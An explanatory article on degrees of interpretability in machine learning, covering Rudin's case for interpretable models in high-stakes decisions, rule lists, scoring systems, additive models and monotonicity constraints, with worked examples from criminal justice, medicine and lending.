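# Degrees of interpretability in machine learning: from fully transparent models to lightly constrained black boxes

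## What a black box is, and what makes a model interpretable

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model makes its predictions. It matters most when those predictions inform high-stakes decisions, such as whether to grant bail or a loan, that can seriously affect a person's health, liberty, money or safety. Some of the models used for these decisions are simple enough to fit on an index card, while others combine so many numbers in so many steps that nobody can follow them.

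*Interpretable Machine Learning* (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, 2020) traces readable models to the linear regressions of Gauss and Legendre in the early nineteenth century. Research under the name "interpretable machine learning" took off only around 2015, once deep neural networks (models that pass their input through many layers of calculation) had become popular. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that interpretability comes in degrees and that high-stakes decisions should rest on interpretable models rather than on black boxes with explanations added afterwards. Much of the debate still centres on these two claims.

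### Models, errors and data

A predictive model is a function that takes facts about a case, called variables, and returns a prediction. A training algorithm searches a large set of candidate functions for one that fits past cases with known outcomes. For a model of reoffending, the past cases might be people who left jail. The variables might be their age and number of earlier arrests, and the outcome might be whether police arrested them again within two years.

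The algorithm that produces a model is easy to confuse with the model itself. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, a risk score used by many US courts, once objected that the search procedure behind a rival model from Rudin and her collaborators was not simple. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, replied that only the complexity of the model matters. A complicated search can produce a three-line rule, and a reader doesn't need to know how the search worked to understand the rule.

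Training error is a model's error on the cases used to fit it. Error on new cases is usually higher because a flexible enough model can fit chance patterns in its training sample, which statisticians call overfitting. Researchers therefore hold back some cases for testing. Northpointe, by then trading as equivant, raised this concern about a two-question rival to its own score. Its *Official Response to Science Advances* suggested that the researchers had "likely" built and tested their scale on the same sample. The company was guessing and had a product to defend, but the concern is sound in general.

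AUC, the area under the curve, is a common measure of how well a model predicts. For a model that predicts rearrest, it is the chance that a randomly chosen person who was arrested again has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who was not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Northpointe (2011), in its guide for COMPAS users, describes values from 0.65 to 0.69 as modest to moderate and values from 0.70 to 0.75 as moderate to strong, and reports AUCs between 0.65 and 0.74 for its own scores. At 0.70, a model ranks about three in ten such pairs in the wrong order. AUC also depends on who is in the sample. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, mention an example from fertility medicine in which many obvious cases had inflated the reported AUC.

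The kind of data also matters. In tabular data, each column means something by itself, such as age or number of past strokes. Raw data come as pixels, sound samples or words, and a single pixel means little by itself. Rudin, in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a statement to the US Senate, adds that the outcomes usually differ. With raw data such as a picture, there either is a chair or there isn't, and a good classifier should be right more than 99% of the time. With tabular data such as criminal records, whether someone will commit a crime after leaving prison is uncertain even to a person who has every record. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, calls these non-noisy and noisy problems. Raw data can also come with noisy problems, since a model that predicts five-year survival from a scan would take pixels as input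 and have a very uncertain outcome.

### Too complicated, or secret

Rudin uses "black box" for a model that people cannot follow for either of two reasons. The function may be too complicated for anyone to comprehend, or its owner may keep it secret. COMPAS shows how far apart those reasons can lie. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, reproduce the formula for its violence score from the company's own guide. In tidier notation it reads:

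$$\text{score} = -w_1\,\text{age} - w_2\,\text{age at first arrest} + w_3\,\text{history of violence} + w_4\,\text{vocation and education} + w_5\,\text{history of noncompliance}$$

This is simple arithmetic, with five terms each multiplied by a weight. But the guide prints only the letter *w* where the weights should be, so a defendant cannot compute the score or check it. If a bank published every weight of a linear model with four hundred variables and a few thousand products of variables, the model would be fully disclosed, but no applicant or loan officer could say what it does. Molnar and colleagues remark that linear models stop being very interpretable once they have hundreds of variables and complex interactions.

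People disagree about how complicated COMPAS is, and Rudin's own descriptions vary. In her 2018 essay she describes it as secret but not complicated, while her paper with Wang and Coker calls it complicated because its questionnaire collects 137 variables. equivant answers that the risk score has six inputs and that most of the questionnaire assesses a person's needs. In their later reply, Rudin and her colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 variables. These counts need not conflict, since one input can be a subscale that combines several questions.

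The number of answers matters because clerks type them in. Rudin supposes that 1% of entries contain an error. If errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one, compared with about 23% of forms with 26 entries. A rate of 23% is still worrying for a score that can affect someone's liberty, but it is much lower than the figure in the original essay.

A model can also be secret from some people and open to others. Northpointe maintained that every agency using its instruments could already see the variables and the scoring logic. Rudin and colleagues pointed out that this leaves out the person being scored.

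Publishing a secret model makes it available for study but doesn't make it less complex. Analysts at least know the variables and form of a complicated public model and can probe its parts, while they may not even be able to submit test cases to a secret one. Rudin also notes that outsiders can easily reconstruct a secret model that has very few terms, so an owner who wants to keep it secret has a reason to add more terms.

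A model's owner can keep it secret and still give honest reasons for its decisions. *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent* (Zhong, Chen and Rudin, 2025) considers a lender whose model is a list of conditions, any one of which leads to a refusal. Suppose one of them is "income below $5,000". The lender can tell a young applicant that it refused her because her income is below $5,000 and her age is 20 or less. The model does refuse everyone who fits that description, but the explanation conceals that age made no difference. Zhong and colleagues count this explanation as faithful, though it is faithful in a rather thin sense. An applicant who waited until she turned 21 would still be refused if her income were still below $5,000.

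### Interpretability as a constraint

An interpretable model, in the sense Rudin and colleagues give the term in their 2021 survey, is one that obeys constraints, chosen for its field of use, that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. They write the task of finding one as an optimisation problem:

$$\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\text{Loss}(f,z_i)\;+\;C\cdot\text{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{InterpretabilityConstraint}(f)$$

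Here *f* is a candidate model and $\mathcal F$ is the family of models being searched, such as all decision trees. There are *n* training cases, and $z_i$ is one case with its outcome. The loss measures how badly *f* does on that case. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the average loss is the training error. The penalty grows as the model gets harder to understand, and *C* sets the penalty's weight. The last part is a condition that *f* must fully satisfy.

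The penalty is a soft constraint, so a model may be large if the extra size improves accuracy enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is the number of terms multiplied by *C*, and *C* is 0.01. A model with 12 terms and 30% training error scores 0.30 + 0.12 = 0.42. One with 5 terms and 33% error scores 0.33 + 0.05 = 0.38, which is better because lower scores are preferred. If *C* is lowered to 0.001, the scores become 0.312 and 0.335, and the larger model is better. With this loss, *C* is the most extra training error that the analyst will accept to remove one term. Analysts can set it by preference or by cross-validation, which means trying several values and testing each on cases not used for fitting.

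A hard constraint, unlike a penalty, cannot be traded for accuracy. Rudin's example of a model that uses both is the scoring system, in which a doctor or judge adds up a few points. Every point value must be a whole number from −10 to 10, so 3.7 is not allowed even if it would make the model more accurate. Each non-zero point value also adds a fixed penalty to the total that the search minimises, which favours sparsity, the use of few variables, rules or terms.

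Choosing the family $\mathcal F$ also constrains the model, often more than anything else in the formula. Rudin and colleagues concede that even a solution to the problem may not be interpretable enough to use, in which case the analyst goes back to the experts and rewrites the penalty. Ruling out candidates can never lower the smallest training loss that the search could reach, but whether it raises the error on new cases is an empirical question.

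### Degrees of constraint

If interpretability comes from constraints, a model can have more or less of it. Rudin describes "a spectrum between fully transparent models" and "models that are lightly constrained in model form". In a fully transparent model, a person can see how all the variables jointly produce the prediction. Her two examples of light constraints are that the prediction must rise as a particular variable rises (a form of monotonicity) and that the model, all else being equal, prefers variables that experts have marked as important. The first is naturally a hard constraint in the optimisation problem, and the second a soft one.

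A lightly constrained model may still be far too complicated to follow. For example, a large neural network can be constrained so that its risk estimate never falls as debt rises. People understand that constraint, but everything else about the network can remain opaque, so it would count as both slightly interpretable and a black box. The 2021 survey handles such cases by separating fully interpretable models, whose whole calculation people can understand, from partially interpretable ones, and it favors fully interpretable models for most tabular problems.

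Rudin argues that no single definition of interpretability could cover every field. For tabular data, sparsity is usually part of what people want because, she notes, they can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Sparsity doesn't help with photographs, since a classifier that looked at only five pixels would be no easier to understand. A better model might compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, as a birdwatcher does. Even among tabular models, the threshold for "simple" varies. Rudin counts any model that fits on an index card or a sheet of paper as simple. She suspects that the statistician Leo Breiman, who thought simplicity and accuracy were in conflict, had in mind only linear models and the decision trees of the 1980s.

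Rudin and colleagues compare interpretability with accuracy, which also has no single measure. Analysts choose among AUC, precision, recall and a dozen others to suit the problem. The comparison is fair but limited, because measures of predictive accuracy compare predictions with recorded outcomes, and Molnar and colleagues point out that there is no known correct explanation to compare a proposed one with.

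### A model that is its own explanation

With a fully transparent model, the calculation itself explains the prediction. A judge reading a rule list, which is a short chain of if-then statements, can point to the rule that applied. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method applied after training. Often this method fits a simpler model to imitate the black box's outputs, and people read that model instead.

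Fidelity is how closely the explanation matches what the black box computes. Matching its outputs is easier than matching how it produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts reoffending from age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data she has seen, an imitation built on race could reproduce most of the predictions while misdescribing how the model reached them. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), a philosophy paper that restates her argument, calls this kind of explanation a how-possibly explanation, meaning an account of one way the black box might work.

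Researchers use the term "interpretable" inconsistently. Molnar and colleagues put both kinds of method under "interpretable machine learning", whereas Rudin uses "interpretable" only for models that people can understand without a second model to explain them.

### Rudin's argument in outline

The case for interpretable models runs as follows.

1. **Accuracy need not suffer.** For most problems with meaningful variables, someone who makes the effort can build an interpretable model that predicts about as well as any black box. Understanding a model also helps analysts find faults in the data, which can make the final model more accurate.
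2. **Post-hoc explanations are unreliable.** An explanation with perfect fidelity would simply be the model again, and nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere, and its users often cannot tell where.
3. **People need to check, correct and supplement predictions.** A defendant may need to find a typing error in his record. A judge may know something that is in no database, such as a new drug treatment programme, and cannot weigh it against a score without knowing what went into the score.
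4. **Therefore** high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models in preference to black boxes with post-hoc explanations.

Rudin (2020), in a talk also titled *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called the first premise the most compelling reason. That premise also limits the rule she proposes for regulators, which would forbid a black box only where an equally accurate interpretable model exists.

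The 2021 survey exempts low-stakes uses such as advertising from its argument, as well as tasks where a person can verify or change the output afterwards, such as tracing the chambers of the heart on a scan. The argument still applies to self-driving cars, even if they are very reliable, because after a crash someone will need to find out why the vision system failed.

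## Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models are at the fully transparent end of Rudin's spectrum, at least when they are small. For tabular data, Rudin and colleagues recommend rule lists and decision trees when categories interact in complicated ways, and additive models for continuous measurements such as age or blood pressure. They recommend scoring systems for hospitals and courts, where staff may need to memorise the model.

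### Rule lists

A reader of a rule list tries its if-then statements in order and stops at the first one that fits. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, introduced CORELS, an algorithm that finds such lists automatically. From records of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, it produced this model of rearrest within two years, which they found about as accurate as COMPAS:

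1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

Three invented people show how the rule list works. Marcus is 19 and has no prior offences. The first rule applies to him, so the prediction is rearrest and the reader can stop there. Dana is a 22-year-old woman with two priors. The first rule doesn't apply to her, but the second does, and it also predicts rearrest. Ruth is 45 and has three priors. She is too old for the first two rules, and the next requires more than three priors, so the last line applies and the prediction is no rearrest.

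Each of them can find the line that decided the case and check the facts in it. If a clerk had typed a fourth offence into Ruth's record by mistake, she could see that the error had changed her prediction. They can also object to the rule itself. A 19-year-old woman with Marcus's record would get the opposite prediction, so the list counts being male against him. Rudin marks sex as an optional variable in her summary of the model, but the list she prints includes it. Because the word "male" appears in the first line, a court can see that the model uses sex and might decide that it should play no part in a bail hearing, whatever the data show.

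Rudin remarks that the list looks like a rule of thumb that somebody could have written without data. That is mostly true, but it has one odd feature that takes a minute to spot. A 22-year-old woman with three priors gets a prediction of rearrest, while a 19-year-old woman with three priors does not, because the second rule starts at age 21. It is hard to imagine anyone choosing that on purpose. The likely cause lies in what CORELS minimises:

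$$R = \text{share of training cases misclassified} + \lambda K$$

Here *K* is the number of if-then rules, excluding the final default, and λ is the penalty weight, written *C* in the general optimisation problem. With λ = 0.01, the example value Angelino and colleagues give, an extra rule must reduce training error by at least one percentage point.

A rule can't correct more cases than it classifies, so every rule in an optimal list must also classify at least 1% of the training cases. Covering women aged 18 to 20 with two or three priors would probably take a fourth rule, and there may be too few of them to justify it. The objective doesn't measure whether the gaps between rules make sense. With λ = 0.01, an optimal list also can't have more than 50 rules, because predicting the more common outcome for everybody misclassifies at most half the cases.

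When CORELS finishes, it provides a certificate of optimality, a proof that no other list scores better on the training cases, given the chosen λ and the yes-or-no conditions the analyst supplied. Different age bands might produce a better list, and accuracy on new people has to be tested separately. Angelino and colleagues also warn against using these lists to make policy. The rules describe who tends to return to custody but don't identify causes, and the objective weights false alarms and missed rearrests equally.

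### Scoring systems

The CORELS list gives only a yes or a no. Doctors often want a degree of risk, and a scoring system can give one by addition. One example, which Ustun and Rudin (2016), in *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*, reproduce, is CHADS₂, a score for stroke risk whose points came from a panel of experts. A patient gets one point each for congestive heart failure, hypertension, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or transient ischaemic attack (a brief blockage sometimes known as a mini-stroke). A table converts the total into a risk:

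| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.0% | 5.9% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 18.2% |

A 78-year-old man gets 1 point for his age, 1 for hypertension and 2 for an earlier stroke. His total of 4 means a risk of 8.5%. If the stroke was another patient's and was recorded in his file by mistake, he could subtract the 2 points himself to get his correct score of 2, which means a risk of 4.0%.

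Ustun and Rudin wanted to learn scores of this kind from data. Their algorithm, RiskSLIM, looks for the whole-number points that minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i s_i}\right)+C_0\times\text{number of non-zero points}$$

where $s_i$ is the total score of person *i*, including a constant that everyone receives, and $y_i$ is +1 if the event happened and −1 if it didn't. The first part, the logistic loss, grows when a person with a high score turns out not to have the event, or the reverse. The second part keeps the score short. The predicted risk is then

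$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

Under this formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of the event by *e*, about 2.7. If a score of one point corresponds to a risk of 15%, two points correspond to about 32% and three to about 57%.

An obvious shortcut to a scoring system is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights. Rudin and colleagues show how this can fail with an example in which the weights 5.3, 6.1, 0.31, 0.30, 0.25 and a series of smaller values are rounded to 5, 6 and zeros. If ten of the lost weights were 0.25 each, someone with all ten characteristics would lose 2.5 from their total, and the rounded model would understate their odds by a factor of $e^{2.5}$, or about 12.

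Analysts can multiply the weights by a constant before rounding so that fewer of them round to zero. But Ustun and Rudin found that scaling and rounding can damage calibration, the match between predicted risks and how often the event occurs, in ways that are difficult to repair. Rounding also makes it hard to impose other requirements, such as allowing at most three age thresholds. When a rounded score performs poorly, the analyst can't tell whether the rounding or the requirements caused it. If an optimal score performs poorly on the training data, the analyst knows that no score meeting those requirements would do better on that data. RiskSLIM still uses rounding to find good candidates quickly, but it rounds one weight at a time and checks the loss at each step.

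The points in a scoring system can be as open to dispute as rules. Rudin and colleagues print a score for sleep apnoea, learned from data, that gives 4 points for being 60 or older, 4 for hypertension, 2 for a body mass index of at least 30, 2 more if it is at least 40, and −6 for being female. Patients who score more than 1 may need a test. A 45-year-old man with a body mass index of 31 scores 2, so he may need one. A woman with the same figures scores −4, and would reach only 0 if she also had hypertension. Perhaps sleep apnoea is that much rarer in women, or perhaps doctors had missed it in women whose records went into the data. Because the score shows the −6, a doctor can at least question it.

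RiskSLIM's developers also used it, with Massachusetts General Hospital, to build 2HELPS2B, a score for seizure risk in critically ill patients. Hospitals use the score when deciding on treatment, which suggests that doctors find it practical at the bedside. Measuring how accurately it predicts seizures requires patients whose records were not used to build it.

### Why the best small model is hard to find

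A three-line rule is easy to write, but finding the best one is much harder because the choices are discrete. An algorithm fitting an ordinary logistic regression can reduce the loss by adjusting each weight slightly. A rule is either in the list or not, and point values must be whole numbers, so there is no gradient to follow.

With 100 possible rules, there are about nine billion ordered lists of five, and the datasets that Angelino and colleagues used involved hundreds of rules. For a score with 20 variables and points from −10 to 10, there are 21²⁰ combinations, or about 3 × 10²⁶. Learning an optimal score or an optimal decision tree is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case, but real datasets are often easier than the worst case.

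CORELS uses a technique called branch and bound to discard many lists at once. Suppose the best list so far scores 0.36, and another list begins with two rules that misclassify 35% of all cases. With the penalty for two rules, its score is at least 0.37. Adding rules cannot lower that score, because later rules don't apply to cases the first two have already decided. CORELS can therefore discard every list that starts with those two rules without evaluating it. When two beginnings contain the same rules in a different order, it keeps only the better one. Rudin reports that the search on the Broward County data took less than a minute.

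RiskSLIM combines branch and bound with a simplified version of the loss, built from straight-line approximations that always lie at or below the true curve. Ustun and Rudin tested it on an artificial dataset with 50,000 cases and 20 variables. A standard algorithm of the same family stalled and had only a poor scoring system after six hours. RiskSLIM found a scoring system within 10% of the best possible objective value in 9 minutes and the optimal one in just under four hours. In their survey, Rudin and colleagues put the practical limit in 2021 at thousands of cases and tens of variables for an hour of computing. An hour is a long wait for an analyst who wants to change a constraint and try again.

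For decision trees, most software avoids the full search. A decision tree is a branching series of questions in which each path ends in a leaf that holds a prediction. CART, a standard method from 1984, picks the single question that best separates the cases, does the same within each branch, and then prunes the result. It never goes back to replace a bad first question, and statisticians call such methods greedy. They work poorly when a question is useful only in combination with another. If a drug helped young women and old men but harmed old women and young men, neither age nor sex alone would predict the drug's effect in a balanced sample, so a greedy method would have no basis for choosing either as the first question.

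Rudin and colleagues use Monk 2, a classic benchmark dataset, to compare two algorithms for building decision trees. CART built a tree with 16 leaves that classified 75.74% of training cases and 69.44% of test cases correctly. GOSDT, which optimises the whole tree at once, found one with 9 leaves that reached 81.07% and 73.15%. Rudin and colleagues chose the example to make a point, and a test gain of less than four percentage points on one benchmark is little guide to how much a typical hospital or bank would gain. But the example does show that a tree can perform poorly because the algorithm failed to find a better one, so a disappointing tree doesn't prove that trees are too simple for the problem.

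In 2021, optimal trees still scaled poorly. The leading methods could handle thousands of cases and tens of yes-or-no variables in about ten minutes, and their running time often grew exponentially with the number of variables. Continuous variables made this worse, because an exact method turns every possible split into a yes-or-no variable. If the people in a dataset have 60 different ages, age alone adds 59 variables. Work on both trees and scores has continued. Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, point to FasterRisk, a newer algorithm for integer scores, and to trees adapted for credit scoring.

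### Additive models

CHADS₂ gives a patient nothing for age at 74 and a full point at 75. An additive model can replace that cliff with a curve. For a yes-or-no outcome, its usual form is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\dots+f_m(x_m)$$

where *p* is the predicted risk, $\beta_0$ is a starting value and each $f_j$ is a curve for one variable. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, the same scale that RiskSLIM's points are on. If every curve is a staircase with a few whole-number steps, the additive model is a scoring system.

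A reader can make a prediction by hand by looking up the height of each curve and adding the heights to a starting value. In an example with invented numbers, a pneumonia patient is 72 and has low blood pressure and asthma. The starting value is −2.5, the age curve adds 0.8, the blood-pressure curve adds 0.6, and asthma subtracts 0.4. The sum, −1.5, corresponds to an 18% risk of death. Without asthma, the same patient would have a sum of −1.1 and a risk of 25%.

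Rudin and colleagues recount a 2015 study by Rich Caruana and colleagues in which, surprisingly, pneumonia patients with asthma did better than those without it. Asthma is a yes-or-no variable, so its "curve" has only two levels, and the level for asthma was the lower one. Caruana and colleagues proposed that doctors knew patients with asthma were in greater danger and gave them better care, so fewer of them died. The data recorded the good outcomes but not how much they were due to the extra care.

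A hospital that used such a model to choose which patients could safely go home would send home people with asthma, depriving them of the care that had made them look safe. In an additive model, an analyst who notices the problem can set the asthma term to zero, or to a positive value that doctors consider realistic, without changing the other curves. The edit may be incomplete if the data also include asthma medication, because that curve may contain some of the same effect. The edit can also be wrong, because the negative term may be accurate for a hospital that only wants to forecast deaths under its existing care. A black box trained on the same records could easily learn the same pattern, but it would have no asthma term to inspect.

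Many analysts now fit additive models as explainable boosting machines, a method from Microsoft Research that Liyanage and Thayasivam (2025) describe in *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*. The algorithm fits a small decision tree on one variable to the model's remaining error, adds the tree's output to that variable's curve, and moves to the next variable, cycling through all of them many times. Because each tree uses a single variable, all the trees for a variable such as age add up to one curve. The algorithm then looks for pairs of variables that matter jointly and adds a term for each pair, which a reader can view as a heat map. Finally, it averages the curves from models trained on different subsamples to reduce the influence of quirks in any one of them. The finished model is a set of lookup tables. In the developers' own benchmark on three public datasets, the method's AUC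 was at least as high as that of XGBoost, a popular black-box method.

Liyanage and Thayasivam also give an example of acting on what the curves show. In their model of which Americans earn more than $50,000 a year, sex was the fourth most important variable. They chose the training settings again, this time penalising any gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income. Sex fell to tenth place, and the AUC fell only from 0.929 to 0.928. This is encouraging, but a lower rank for sex doesn't prove that the gap closed, since a variable such as marital status can carry some of the same information.

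The modeller has to judge how smooth to make the curves. Smooth curves are easier to read, and jagged ones may only reflect chance, but Rudin and colleagues mention a study that found a jump in mortality around retirement age, which a strong preference for smoothness would have flattened.

### When rules and curves multiply

All of these models become harder to follow as they grow, even though nothing in them is hidden. In a long rule list, the 30th rule applies only to people who meet its condition and matched none of the first 29 rules, so a reader has to check all 30 to understand it. Even in the CORELS list, Ruth gets a "no" only because she matches none of the three rules before it.

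An additive model with 60 curves has a similar problem. A reader can understand any one curve but will struggle to tell which combinations of values lead to high risk. Pairwise terms can quickly make the model harder to follow, because 30 variables form 435 possible pairs. Once the model has a joint term for age and blood pressure, the age curve alone no longer shows the whole effect of age. Rudin and colleagues acknowledge that too many curves can overwhelm a doctor, and note that boosting, the technique behind explainable boosting machines, does not naturally produce models with few terms.

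Lumadjeng and colleagues start from a model of loan default that multiplies together 42 features, each raised to its own power, such as 1.19 or −0.85. No loan officer could use this single equation to explain a refusal, although its makers classed it as interpretable. Lumadjeng and colleagues kept only the features with the largest powers, then replaced the powers with something coarser. In their worked example, which has three conditions, high use of available credit scores 5 points, a short time in employment 3 and a low age 1, and the lender flags anyone with at least 6. A still simpler version ignores the points and flags anyone who meets two conditions.

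Both versions flag an applicant with high credit use and a short time in employment, who has 8 points and meets two conditions. Their results differ for a young applicant with a short time in employment and low credit use, who also meets two conditions but has only 4 points.

Across four financial datasets, Lumadjeng and colleagues found that dropping the weak features barely reduced predictive performance, and that a simplified rule could still predict well when it no longer ranked people as the original equation did. The simplified rule is therefore a new model. If a lender decides with the original equation but shows applicants the simplified rule, the rule becomes a post-hoc explanation with imperfect fidelity. The lender can avoid this by making decisions with the simplified rule, which is how Lumadjeng and colleagues tested each of their simplified versions.

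### Short reasons from large models

Some models can be large and still give each person a short reason. Rudin's example is a lender that refuses a loan if at least one of these statements is true:

- the credit history is too short and there is at least one bad past trade (a trade is a credit account);
- there are at least four bad past trades;
- there is at least one recent delinquency and a high percentage of delinquent trades.

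Logicians call this form an "or" of "ands". Unlike the rules in a list, the statements have no order, and matching one is enough for a refusal. An applicant with a long credit history, two bad trades, a recent missed payment and a high percentage of delinquent trades matches only the third statement. The lender can show her that statement alone as a complete reason for the refusal, because the model refuses everyone who fits it, whatever else is in their file. This would be true even if the model had hundreds of statements.

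Only refusals have short explanations. An approval means that every statement was false, so the full reason for it is as long as the model. Rudin assumes that the lender has to justify only refusals, which is reasonable for loans but less so for bail, where a victim may want to know why the court released someone. An applicant who matches several statements needs to see all of them, because she could fix one and still be refused because of another. An auditor looking for a mistake like the one about asthma has to read the whole set of statements, since the short reasons for individual decisions don't help.

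A falling rule list is a rule list in which the predicted risk must go down from each rule to the next, so the most urgent cases get the shortest explanations. A hospital would identify its patients in greatest danger with the first rule or two, and only low-risk patients would need the long series of conditions further down. The constraint rules out most possible lists, but Rudin and colleagues report that it makes the best remaining one harder to find.

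## Monotonicity: requiring a prediction to move in one direction

The CORELS list predicts rearrest for a woman with three prior offences if she is 22, but not if she is 19. A monotonicity constraint could prevent this oddity by requiring that predicted risk never rise with age when everything else stays the same. This is one of Rudin's light constraints, and analysts can also impose it on a network with thousands of parameters.

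### One variable at a time

A function *f* is monotonically increasing in variable *d* if, for every pair of cases *x* and *x′* that differ only in that variable,

$$x'_d \ge x_d \;\Rightarrow\; f(x') \ge f(x)$$

Reversing the second inequality gives a decreasing function. *Monotonic Calibrated Interpolated Look-Up Tables* (Gupta, Cotter and colleagues, 2015) uses the price of a used car as an example. If two cars differ only in the distance they have travelled, the model should never predict a higher price for the one with more kilometres. A model fitted to a small, noisy sample can easily break this rule, for example if one well-kept car sold for a high price after 120,000 kilometres.

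The definition covers every possible pair of inputs, including cars that nobody has ever sold. It requires only that the price never goes up as mileage increases, so the price can stay level between 120,000 and 130,000 kilometres, and a model that does not use mileage at all is still monotone in mileage.

### Checking every input from the corners of a table

Checking monotonicity is hard for most complicated functions, so Gupta and colleagues at Google chose a model for which it is easy, the interpolated look-up table. It works like the sine tables in old textbooks, which listed values at regular intervals and left readers to estimate those in between, except that a training algorithm chooses the values in the table.

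The smallest table for two inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, has one value per corner of a square. One of the examples from Gupta and colleagues has these values:

| | Second input = 0 | Second input = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **First input = 0** | 0 | 0.4 |
| **First input = 1** | 1 | 0.4 |

Inside the square, the prediction is an average of the four corners, and nearer corners get more weight:

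$$f(x_1,x_2)=0(1-x_1)(1-x_2)+0.4(1-x_1)x_2+1\,x_1(1-x_2)+0.4\,x_1x_2$$

At the centre, each corner has a weight of one quarter, so the prediction is (0 + 0.4 + 1 + 0.4) / 4 = 0.45.

To check the first input, a reader compares the corners that differ only in that input. The value rises from 0 to 1 in one column and stays at 0.4 in the other. It never falls, so the function is increasing in the first input. For the second input, the value rises from 0 to 0.4 in the top row but falls from 1 to 0.4 in the bottom row, so the function is not monotone in that input.

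Those few comparisons settle the matter for every point in the square because the slope at any point is a weighted average of the differences between neighbouring corners:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1}=(1-x_2)(1-0)+x_2(0.4-0.4)=1-x_2$$

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2}=(1-x_1)(0.4-0)+x_1(0.4-1)=0.4-x_1$$

The weights are never negative, so if none of the corner differences is negative, the slope can't be negative anywhere. If one of them is negative, the function breaks the rule along that edge. In the example, raising the second input increases the prediction when the first input is below 0.4 and reduces it when the first input is above 0.4.

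Training a monotone table means minimising the loss subject to one inequality for each pair of neighbouring corners. With two values per input, a table with 5 inputs has 32 corners and 80 such pairs. A table with 16 inputs has 65,536 corners, and constraining 15 of the inputs requires 491,520 inequalities. Gupta and colleagues found it impractical to compute the exact correction for all the constraints at every training step, so they used a faster approximate correction that still satisfied every inequality.

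A table with two values per input is rather rigid, so each input can first pass through its own curve, which might make the first 50,000 kilometres count for more than the next 50,000. If the curve only goes up, the whole model stays monotone. A model that used these curves to score how well adverts matched web searches had 57 parameters, while the best version without curves needed a finer table with 1,024.

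### Guaranteed or only encouraged

Using a look-up table with these inequalities is one way to restrict the form of a model so that training can produce only monotone functions. A linear model with no negative weights is the simplest example, but it is too inflexible for many problems. Other methods train the model without this restriction and then correct it, for example by pruning a decision tree until no pair of leaves violates the order. Gupta and colleagues also mention a method that trains many trees on random subsets of the data and picks one that happens to be monotone.

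Relabelling instead changes the outcomes in the training data. If a car sold for $400 more than an otherwise identical car with fewer kilometres, the analyst can replace both prices with their average and then fit a model to the relabelled data. Whether the model is monotone between those cases depends on how it interpolates.

A penalty is usually the easiest method to add. It raises the training loss whenever the prediction moves the wrong way at a point the algorithm checks, but a finite number of checks can't cover every input. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, call this soft monotonicity and note that it works poorly on inputs unlike the training data because the penalty usually applies only to training cases. Hard monotonicity is built into the model's structure and holds for every input.

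Gupta and colleagues list 19 earlier methods, 14 of which guarantee a monotone result. Nearly all of them were tested only on small datasets, and just one on more than 3,500 cases.

### Monotone neural networks

The obvious way to make a neural network monotone is to forbid negative weights. This limits the shapes the network can represent if it uses the popular ReLU unit, which outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive input through unchanged. The slope of a ReLU never decreases as its input grows, and layers of ReLUs with non-negative weights have the same property. Such a network can represent a default risk that rises faster and faster as debt grows, but not one that rises and then levels off.

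Older designs used S-shaped units, which flatten at both ends. These units are harder to train and make the whole prediction flatten somewhere beyond the data. Sartor and colleagues proved that a network can avoid both problems by alternating units that flatten on the left with units that flatten on the right. Four layers are then enough to approximate any monotone function.

Researchers are still looking for better structures. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) gains flexibility by taking the minimum of several monotone networks, each fed a different monotone summary of the inputs. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) builds a hard monotonicity constraint into networks whose connections are all curves a person can plot, so a reader may be able to inspect more than the direction of the final prediction.

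Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, instead trained an ordinary network with a penalty and then tried to prove that it was monotone. An optimisation program searches the whole permitted range of inputs for the lowest slope in any constrained variable. If that slope is zero or more, the network is monotone. If it is negative, or the program can't rule out a negative slope, the analyst raises the penalty and trains again.

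Plots can miss violations that this search finds. Using data on COMPAS and reoffending, Liu and colleagues trained a network with a penalty to discourage its prediction from falling when any of 4 of its 13 variables increased. For one person, the plots of all four variables looked monotone. Yet lowering several of the four together, with the other nine unchanged, raised the prediction. The plots missed this because they varied only one variable at a time.

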